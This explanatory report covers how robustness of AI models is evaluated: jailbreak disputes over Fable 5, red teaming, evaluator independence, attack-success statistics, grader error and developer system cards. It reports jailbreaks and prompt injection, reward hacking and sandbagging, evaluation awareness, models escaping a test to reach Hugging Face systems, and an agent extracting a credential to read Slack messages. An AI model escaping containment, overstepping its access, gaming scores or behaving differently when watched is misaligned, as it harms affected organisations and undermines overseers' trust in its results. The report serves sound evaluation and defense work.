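# Robustness evaluations of AI models: who should run them, how often, and under what incentives

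## What robustness evaluations are and who runs them

A robustness evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model and the protections around it keep behaving as intended when inputs vary, conditions change or someone tries to make them fail. Developers run these tests before and after releasing a model. Government institutes, nonprofits, consultancies, academics and occasionally a developer's business partners also run them. Companies use the results to decide whether to release or buy a model, and governments increasingly want to use them too. Using the results is difficult because the company selling a model usually knows the most about it.

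### A disputed claim

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released two products that share one underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer protections, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, and released Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger protections. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), several private organisations and the company's own staff had attacked Fable 5's protections for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a technique that unlocks a wide range of prohibited capabilities rather than one narrow behaviour.

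Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, traced the order to a report from Amazon. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's protections and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one.

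Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disputed how much it mattered. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on ordinary coding work. The government lifted the order on 30 June. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports that the Commerce Secretary reserved the right, in a letter, to bring the restrictions back.

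A hospital or bank thinking of buying Fable 5 that month had the developer's claim, a partner's counterexample and a government order whose reasons nobody had published. It had no agreed scale for rating the counterexample. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments have no standard for when to act on one.

Better evidence arrived in late July from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, which attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that these costs differed by more than a factor of 100, with no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000. This is decent support for the claim that Fable 5 was harder to misuse than some of its rivals. It doesn't show that Fable 5 is impossible to misuse,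 which Anthropic never claimed. Fable 5 had also gained its new classifier by then, so the figure may not describe the version that Amazon's researchers got past.

### What is under test

Robustness is the degree to which a model or system keeps behaving as intended under varied inputs, changed conditions or deliberate attack. The phrase "model or system" can refer to any of three objects.

A robustness evaluation can test the model alone, meaning the trained network that turns an input into an output, or the model with its safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitors and access rules meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. The public almost always uses the model with its safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a study of how people evaluate general-purpose models, calls this a "filtered" model, because extra components control which prompts reach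 the network and which outputs reach the user. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share a network, but a result about one does not carry over to the other.

A test of the model alone captures the effect of refusal training, which changes the network itself. But it misses the other safeguards that Anthropic lists for Fable 5 (classifiers, access controls and monitoring after the fact) because they sit outside the network.

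The remaining object of evaluation is the agent, a model that runs in a loop with tools to browse the web, execute code or send messages. An agent can fail in ways a chatbot cannot, because a harmful instruction may reach it through a web page it reads rather than from its user, and its mistakes include actions as well as text. Agents are also harder to measure reliably. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance to the result.

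The kind of stress an evaluation applies matters as much as the system it tests. A shop's customer-service assistant, for example, can face three kinds. The first is natural variation, as when a customer who asks about refunds with two spelling mistakes gets a different answer from one who spelled everything correctly. This is common, since slight changes in a prompt can shift a model's output a good deal. The second is a change in conditions, as when the shop connects the assistant to its order database and opens in Portugal. No one is attacking the assistant, but it now works under untested conditions. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* treats such changes, including a new search tool or further training for a special field, as reasons to test again. The third is a deliberate attack, as when someone pretends to be the store manager to get another customer's address.

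Natural variation and deliberate attacks call for different standards of success, because attackers search for weak spots. Suppose an assistant fails on one request in a thousand. That rate may be acceptable for misspelt refund questions. But an attacker who can make a thousand independent attempts at the same odds has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999^1000), and once is enough. A good score under natural variation is therefore very weak evidence that an assistant can withstand attack.

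Industry documents use "robustness" in a second sense, which can mislead. In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, which the large developers set up, uses "robustness assessment" to mean outsiders examining a safety claim with methods different from the developer's. "Robustness" here describes the evidence for the claim. An outside test of a model's biological knowledge could therefore qualify even if no one varied an input or attacked a safeguard.

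### Evaluation, assessment, audit and red teaming

An evaluation is a particular test or measurement of a model or system. An assessment is a broader judgement about whether the evidence, including evaluations, supports a claim. In the Fable 5 dispute, the finding that the model wrote certain exploit code is an evaluation result. Anthropic and the Commerce Department looked at the same behaviour but reached different assessments of whether the model was safe enough for the public.

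Many people conflate producing a fact with weighing a body of evidence. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a LessWrong post, criticises this and argues that the two jobs are so different that one organisation gains little by doing both. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between "measurement", which produces a number, and "evaluation", which puts it in context. Comparing documents therefore requires checking what each author means by "evaluation".

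"Audit" is defined even less consistently. Of the 16 experts the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed, two described evaluations as a part of auditing, and two others described audits as a kind of evaluation. The speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* counted two or perhaps three definitions among the earlier talks at the same event. The point the Institute's interviewees agreed on most was that evaluations concern the model's behaviour, while audits can also cover how a company develops, deploys and governs its models.

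An audit is best defined here as an independent assessment of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for something similar, in which outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The stated standard is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. In June 2026 there was none for the severity of a jailbreak, so an auditor of Fable 5's safeguards could have checked whether Anthropic's statements were accurate but would have had little else to assess the product against.

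Red teaming is open-ended testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail. It is usually contrasted with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce scores for comparing models. Red teaming examines a system in more depth, but its results are harder to compare. UK AISI notes that its expert red teaming takes more effort than automated tests, covers fewer areas and usually tries each scenario only once. A single success proves that a failure exists, but it does not establish the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the prohibited result.

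A red team that finds nothing provides even weaker evidence. Its strength depends on who the attackers were and how long they had, which is why Anthropic reported the hours. When it launched Fable 5, the company also said that complete robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible. UK AISI, an outside evaluator, considers the science too young for such evaluations to certify any system as safe.

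### Internal, contracted and independent

In an internal evaluation, the developer's own staff test the model. In a contracted evaluation, an outside body that the developer chooses and gives access to tests it, whether or not the developer pays for the work. In an independent evaluation, the developer does not choose, pay or control the body that tests the model.

The words "whether or not it pays" are included because money is only one of the ties between evaluators and AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, says it takes no payment from AI companies. But NPR reports that METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with them, because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free.

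Most public statements use none of these three terms. They use "third-party", which covers both contracted and independent work. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's classification, first-party evaluators work for the developer, and second-party evaluators act for an organisation with a commercial interest in the model, such as a prospective customer. Everyone else is a third party, including evaluators whom the developer hires, evaluators whom a government appoints or employs, and academics, journalists or civil society groups who test on their own initiative, sometimes without the developer's knowledge. A consultancy working to a developer's brief and a doctoral student with an ordinary paid account therefore both count as third parties.

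Evaluators do not all face the same pressures. The Institute observes that a client's explicit and implicit instructions affect how critical a hired evaluator will be. Some developers want a hard test, while others may only want results that look like compliance. The Frontier Model Forum consistently describes third-party assessment as contracted work, in which developers "engage" assessors at the times and depths the developers expect to be useful.

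"Independent" is also being used more loosely. OpenAI used it in November 2026 for four outside organisations, although, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out, in many cases OpenAI approves the team members and can choose which staff they speak to. To set a minimum for independence, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that an evaluator keep full editorial control, that no leading AI company own or govern it or do other significant business with it, and that its reward never depend on its findings. These conditions would rule out many arrangements, but an evaluator could meet all of them and still have been chosen solely by the developer. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) goes further and argues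 that the Forum's detailed standard overlooks pending job offers and the hope of future access.

Two of Fable 5's testers do not fit neatly into these categories. Government institutes do not take orders from developers, but they need a developer's consent to test where no law requires access, so they fall between contracted and independent. Amazon is closest to what the Ada Lovelace Institute calls a second party, because it offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. It had no obvious commercial reason to make a product it helps to sell look bad, which arguably makes its finding more credible.

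### How the field reached this point, to 2024

The study of robustness is older than chatbots. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that an image classifier could mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Academic researchers then spent years publishing defences against such attacks and new attacks against those defences. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich created a standard test of robustness to natural variation by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and snow, to a well-known set of photographs, each at five levels of severity. Classifiers had become far more accurate over the preceding years, but their resistance to corruption had hardly improved relative to that accuracy.

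Image classifiers can be scored against a right answer for each picture, but language models produce open-ended text. Many of their possible failures are a matter of judgement, so developers began to use human testers. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe the model. It also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team (later METR) tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without help. According to OpenAI's own account, the Center tested only earlier versions, not the one released, and outside testers have complained of similar limits ever since.

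Governments began setting up their own evaluation bodies in November 2023, when the UK founded what was then called the AI Safety Institute and the United States announced a counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Japan, Singapore, Canada and France followed. One of the UK institute's first published tests covered four public language models that it did not name. According to Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs*, all four were "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", and some gave harmful answers even without a jailbreak. Safeguards have improved since then. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took forty times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request.

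At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and to consider internal and outside evaluations as appropriate. 27 countries and the European Union also recognised that governments have a role in setting such thresholds. Two months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that companies still decided which tests to run, that evaluators without an existing relationship with the companies struggled to get access, and that results did not always change a decision to release.

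### Five decisions behind every result

In 2024, developers made most of the decisions about robustness evaluations: who tests, what access testers get, how often they test, who pays and who may publish the results. The Fable 5 case suggests that developers often still make these decisions.

Anthropic's statement names the testers from two governments but not the private ones, and it does not mention payment. It also does not mention Amazon, which made the finding that took the product off the market. What testers can find depends on their access, which now ranges from a public chat window to a desk inside the company. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think OpenAI's program for inside testers gives them too little access. Timing also matters because products change. Fable 5 had a new classifier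 within three weeks of launch, so the thousands of hours of earlier attacks had tested a system without it.

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is the developer's account of a government body's judgement. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the earlier order, which had suggested the opposite, was a private letter.

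## How a robustness claim becomes a measured result

CAISI reportedly called Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Before measuring that claim, an evaluator would have to decide what the safeguards should prevent, who is attacking them, which version of the product they are attacking, how long they may keep trying, and who judges whether an attempt has worked. Any of these decisions can change the result a great deal.

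Suppose the shop from the earlier example wants to know whether its assistant will give one customer's address to another. An evaluator makes 300 attempts and obtains no addresses, and the shop tells its customers that their data is safe. The 300 failed attempts may be good evidence for that claim or close to worthless.

### The claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that evaluators mostly test three kinds of claim. A capability claim describes what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its best performance (elicitation). A safeguard claim describes how well protections hold against a particular behaviour or attack. A comparison claim describes how different models perform under equivalent conditions. Each kind needs a suitable harness (the tools, prompts, memory and control code through which a model runs in a test).

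| Kind of claim | Suitable set-up | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The strongest harness and budget that a capable user could reasonably have | The harness, the effort allowed, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
| Safeguard | The strongest credible attack by the assumed attacker | The behaviour at issue, the safeguards in place, the general attack strategy, the harness and the effort allowed |
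| Comparison | The same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, with a shared harness or a set of harnesses fixed in advance | The shared conditions, the cost and the known limitations |

A single run rarely serves two of these purposes. A shared harness makes a comparison fair, but it may understate what a model can do if it lacks a feature that model needs. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available.

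The Fable 5 dispute mixed two kinds of claim. Amazon's finding was about safeguards and Anthropic's reply was about capability, so evidence for one does not settle the other.

OpenAI sells the models that such evaluators test, so its advice deserves some suspicion. Most of the advice would make a model look more dangerous, which makes it more credible. But OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, and its advice doesn't cover how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave.

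Even the right kind of claim needs exact wording. "Our customers' data is safe" is too vague to test. "The assistant does not disclose a stored address to anyone who isn't logged in as that customer" is testable, because two people reading the same transcript would nearly always agree on whether it happened. Harmful content is harder to define. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, examined a published set of requests meant to break AI companies' usage policies. It found that of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two broke no rule. Answering those two requests raises a model's measured failure rate even though the answers are not failures.

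### The assumed attacker

The evaluator has to state what the attacker knows about the defence, which parts of the system the attacker can reach, and how much time and money the attacker has. A system that withstands a bored customer for ten minutes may still fail against a fraudster with a week and a budget.

The cheapest approach is to replay a fixed list of known attacks. This is easy to repeat and can show that a new version has got worse. But it overstates robustness, because the developer can train the model or tune its filters on the same list. The product may then reject the familiar wording but still comply when the same request is worded differently. A fixed list also doesn't test the model against attackers who adapt, such as a fraudster who reads a refusal and tries something else.

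The remedy is adaptive testing, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Academic researchers have long asked for this. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) traces the requirement to a methodology by Tramèr and colleagues and cites later work showing that non-adaptive tests systematically overestimate robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

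A failed adaptive attack is still hard to interpret, because the attacker may have been unskilled. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that read untrusted material, is a good example of how to report such a failure. The researchers tried an automated adaptive attack, but it received no signal it could use to improve. So they did not count its failure as evidence of robustness, and they limited their claim to attacks chosen without reference to the defended model.

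How strongly a failed attack supports a robustness claim depends on how well the attack separates weak systems from strong ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates this with invented rates. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. Its failure is then nine times as likely against a strong system as against a weak one, which is strong evidence from one campaign. If the team instead breaks 85% of strong systems, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely against a strong system, which is weak evidence. To estimate these rates, evaluators have to run the attack on a reference model with a known weakness. Kaur, who works for a security firm, reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the rates.

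### The exact configuration

The shop's 300 attempts tested one checkpoint (a version of the model saved at one point in training) with one set of instructions, filters, tools and settings. If the shop changes any of these, the result may no longer hold.

Evaluators sometimes deliberately test a different configuration from the public one. OpenAI (2026) notes that some outside cyber evaluations use lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability. This is sensible for a capability claim, but the scores are not evidence of how the public product behaves.

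The final version of a safeguard can also go unchecked by accident. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the model's safety document, OpenAI reports that it updated its cyber safeguards after UK AISI broke them, but that a configuration fault kept UK AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI adds that this version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns. That result is useful, but the test was closer to replaying a fixed list of attacks than to a fresh attack.

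### The effort budget

Evaluators can measure effort in expert hours, attempts, money or, when an AI agent does the work, tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). OpenAI cites UK AISI's tests on cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, and a score measured while performance is still rising is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

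UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an even larger effect on narrower cyber tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the strongest models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. But on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. Attackers can often see whether an attempt has worked, so safeguard tests probably resemble the cyber tasks more than the medical ones.

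UK AISI has found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each equal gain takes about twice as many additional tokens as the one before. It cautions that its samples are too small to estimate the rates precisely. The price of a given number of tokens also depends heavily on the model. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, a 100-million-token test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

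Because attackers care about money, OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of working. An attack that costs $2 and works 1% of the time costs $200 per success on average, which a fraudster may consider good value. FAR.AI similarly estimates what it costs to jailbreak each model. These estimates help buyers compare products even when nearly every defence eventually fails and attack success rates are all close to 100%.

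OpenAI also warns that too large a budget can overstate a problem. That objection is fair if the robustness claim is only about casual misuse. But a developer could use it to dismiss almost any unwelcome result, which is a good reason to specify the attacker and the budget before testing starts.

### The grader

Someone has to decide which attempts succeeded. In the shop's case, a program can do this by searching each transcript for stored addresses. For open-ended text, evaluators often use another AI model as the grader, and that model makes mistakes.

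These mistakes have a predictable effect. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The measured rate will then on average be

tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems with the same true attack success rate, 50%, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the grader recognises 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. A reader would conclude that the first system is clearly safer, although only the grader's errors differ.

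Chouldechova and colleagues point to an earlier study in which two graders often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Such errors distort results most when real failures are rare. If a system never fails and the grader wrongly flags 2% of its answers, the measured failure rate is 2%, all of it grader error. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of the grades by hand and publish the grader's error rates for each system.

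### The statistic

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. It should come with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, it would contain the true rate 95% of the time. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The rate is 1.2%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, so the true rate could plausibly be two and a half times the measured rate.

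None of the shop's evaluator's 300 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 attempts the bound is about 1%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a hundred attempts of this kind will succeed.

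Whether 1% is good enough depends on the harm. A test with no failures is weak evidence against rare ones, because a test of ordinary size would probably miss them. Kaur calculates that if a model's true failure rate is one in a thousand, a 520-prompt benchmark will still show no failures 59% of the time, and that getting this below 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

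All of this holds only if the attempts are independent, and they seldom are, because evaluators tend to write a few dozen basic requests and then produce variants of each. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If the shop's 300 attempts were 30 families of ten, and ρ was 0.1, they were equivalent to about 158 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a fuller model where the difference matters. When an expert makes a hundred adaptive attempts, each building on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial.

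Repeated attempts raise an attacker's odds of success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 63% for p = 1% and k = 100.

This formula can mislead when p is an average over many behaviours. Suppose an evaluator tests many prohibited behaviours and finds an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every behaviour has p = 1%, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts at each will obtain about 63% of them. If half the behaviours have p = 0 and half have p = 2%, the average is still 1%, but the attacker will obtain none of the first half and 87% of the second, or 43% overall. Anyone trying to fix the product would want to know which behaviours are in which half, and they can't tell from the average.

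Real results are often this uneven across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and varies on the rest. GPT-5.5 shows a similar pattern on UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, solving 66.7% of them on a single attempt and 90.5% within five. If every task had been equally hard, five independent attempts would have solved 99.6% of them. The margins of error are wide, but GPT-5.5 probably fails a few of the tasks even with repeated attempts.

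Comparing attack success rates is misleading when they are measured differently. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported an 89% success rate for their own attack and 31% for a rival one. The 89% is the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% is based on a single response per request. With 392 responses, even a 1% chance each time gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The rival attack may still be worse, but we can't tell from these figures.

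Comparing two models also takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur estimates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Using the same prompts for both models helps, because the evaluator can then run a paired test based on the prompts where the models' results differ. OpenAI does this in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant. It marks declines in two categories of prohibited content as statistically significant, but not a fall from 0.904 to 0.827 on hateful content, which may therefore be due to chance.

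### Validity checks

A precise number can still measure the wrong thing, often because of reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's raw results pointed to a horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking.

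For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. METR (2026) estimated about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. It does not consider any of these numbers robust. METR was right to publish all three, since any one alone would have looked far more certain than it was.

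Finding shortcuts takes work. METR runs each task six times, flags suspicious runs both automatically and by hand, and has several people review the flagged runs. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue that evaluators of agents must examine the whole record of an agent's steps as well as the outcome. These records are so long that evaluators increasingly use other AI systems to read them, and those systems need evaluating too.

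Refusals are the desired result in a safeguard test, but they make it harder to measure what a model knows in a capability test. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its test sets. On the questions they did answer, they scored higher than the pre-release model being tested. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have understated both models' knowledge. Excluding refusals could also skew the scores, because the refused questions may have been harder.

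Faulty tasks are another problem. Researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one customer-service benchmark for agents. METR (2026) changed or removed some of its own tasks because they were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on, and then re-estimated 14 models. Contamination, where a model has already seen the test or its answers, inflates capability scores, and it can also inflate robustness scores if the model has trained on the attacks.

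The hardest problem to correct is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It may lead the model to behave better than usual or to underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it a reason to score below 50%, but the model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. However, in 52% of these samples, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour, compared with none in the comparison condition. The high score is reassuring, but the model might have behaved differently if it had not suspected a test.

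According to Forkast, Apollo warned that a drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's *stated* awareness of being tested may mean that the model is less aware or only that its awareness is harder to see. The shop's assistant might likewise guard addresses from an obvious tester but give them to a plausible customer. Repeating the same obvious attempts would not reveal this, so the evaluator has to make the test look like ordinary use.

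### Ordinary variation and agent reliability

A shop that mainly wants to know whether its assistant will process refunds correctly next week learns little from a safeguard test. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of reliability without an attacker. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a general assistant benchmark and on the 26 verified tasks in the customer-service benchmark.

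The researchers repeated every task five times under identical conditions, and also gave the agents five rewordings of each instruction. In other runs they gave tools a 20% chance of failing, or changed details such as the names and formats tools used when returning data. Their robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. This separates robustness from ability, but an agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks under both ordinary and changed conditions gets a perfect score.

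An agent's consistency score on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36, which seems reasonable if the agent is, for example, a refund system that rejects one in five valid claims at random.

Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. The evidence covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each, and the near-perfect scores on broken tools may reflect easy tests. Still, it is decent evidence that a buyer cannot infer reliability from a high accuracy score.

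Tests of ordinary variation also need inputs that resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared two popular attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. An attack benchmark may differ from everyday traffic for good reason, but the shop then can't use its failure rate to estimate how often ordinary customers will have trouble.

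### What a report must state

OpenAI's recommended contents cover the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. Kaur and Chouldechova and colleagues add the statistical details. Together, they ask for roughly this:

- the exact claim, what counts as success, and the assumed attacker's knowledge, access and resources;
- the model version, settings, tools, harness and safeguards, and any difference from the public product;
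- the effort allowed, in attempts, tokens, time and money, and whether results were still improving when it ran out;
- how the evaluators chose the test inputs, and whether the attacks adapted to the defence;
- who or what graded the results, with error rates for each system;
- the raw counts s and n, what counts as one attempt, how many responses each request received, and a confidence interval that allows for related attempts;
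- what the evaluators found when they looked for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, faulty tasks, sandbagging and evaluation awareness, and how this changed the score.

Some details of a robustness evaluation have to stay confidential, because a full account of a successful attack would also show others how to repeat it. Developers can still publish the counts, but in a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, and none that described how the attempts were related.

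In an honest report, the shop would state that an evaluator tested the live assistant with all its filters on, using 300 attempts from a fixed list, grouped into 30 families of ten. A program searched the replies for stored addresses, and no attempt succeeded. If results within each family are only weakly related, the success rate for attacks of this kind is probably below about 2%. The shop would also state that nobody has yet tested the assistant against an attacker who adapts.

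## How developers test their own models

Most public information about a model's robustness comes from the company that sells it, usually in a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Both companies have since released newer flagship models, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The September cards are still worth reading closely because they followed a summer in which models from both companies got into other organisations' real systems during tests.

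### From checkpoint to release

OpenAI starts testing a model while it is still in training. An AI system called GPT-Red tries to make the model follow malicious instructions. OpenAI then trains the model to resist these attacks while still completing legitimate tasks, a method called adversarial training.

The developer must then decide when its own staff may use the model. A coding agent with access to company systems can do damage long before customers use it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how several OpenAI models escaped an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI later introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which come before staff can use a model widely, and an initial period of restricted use. Anthropic also reviews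 models before internal deployment, according to its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

OpenAI then runs the model through the tests that fill most of the system card. For jailbreaks, it replays a fixed set of hostile prompts about violence, biology and cybersecurity. Half come from a "held-out" attacker, whose prompts OpenAI never used in training. OpenAI also runs adaptive attackers that talk to the model over several turns. If an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

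People also carry out some of the attacks. At an October 2024 workshop, Victoria Westerhoff, who leads Microsoft's internal AI red team, described bringing in colleagues from across the company and outside experts on particular harms, according to a summary by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. For Astra, OpenAI took some test requests from human red teaming and others from difficult real conversations. It also re-ran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that those vulnerabilities were still fixed.

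In its most elaborate test, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, generate that turn again with simulated tools. A monitoring model then flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, the gap in flags was about the same.

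The last step is deciding whether to release the model. Large developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. Astra crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger protections, so crossing even the Critical threshold does not rule out release. Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 had crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons, partly because the model shared several weaknesses with an earlier one.

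### What the two cards disclose

The cards are most informative on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a firm that makes automated red-teaming tools, on a benchmark of 1,810 attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed on this benchmark was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

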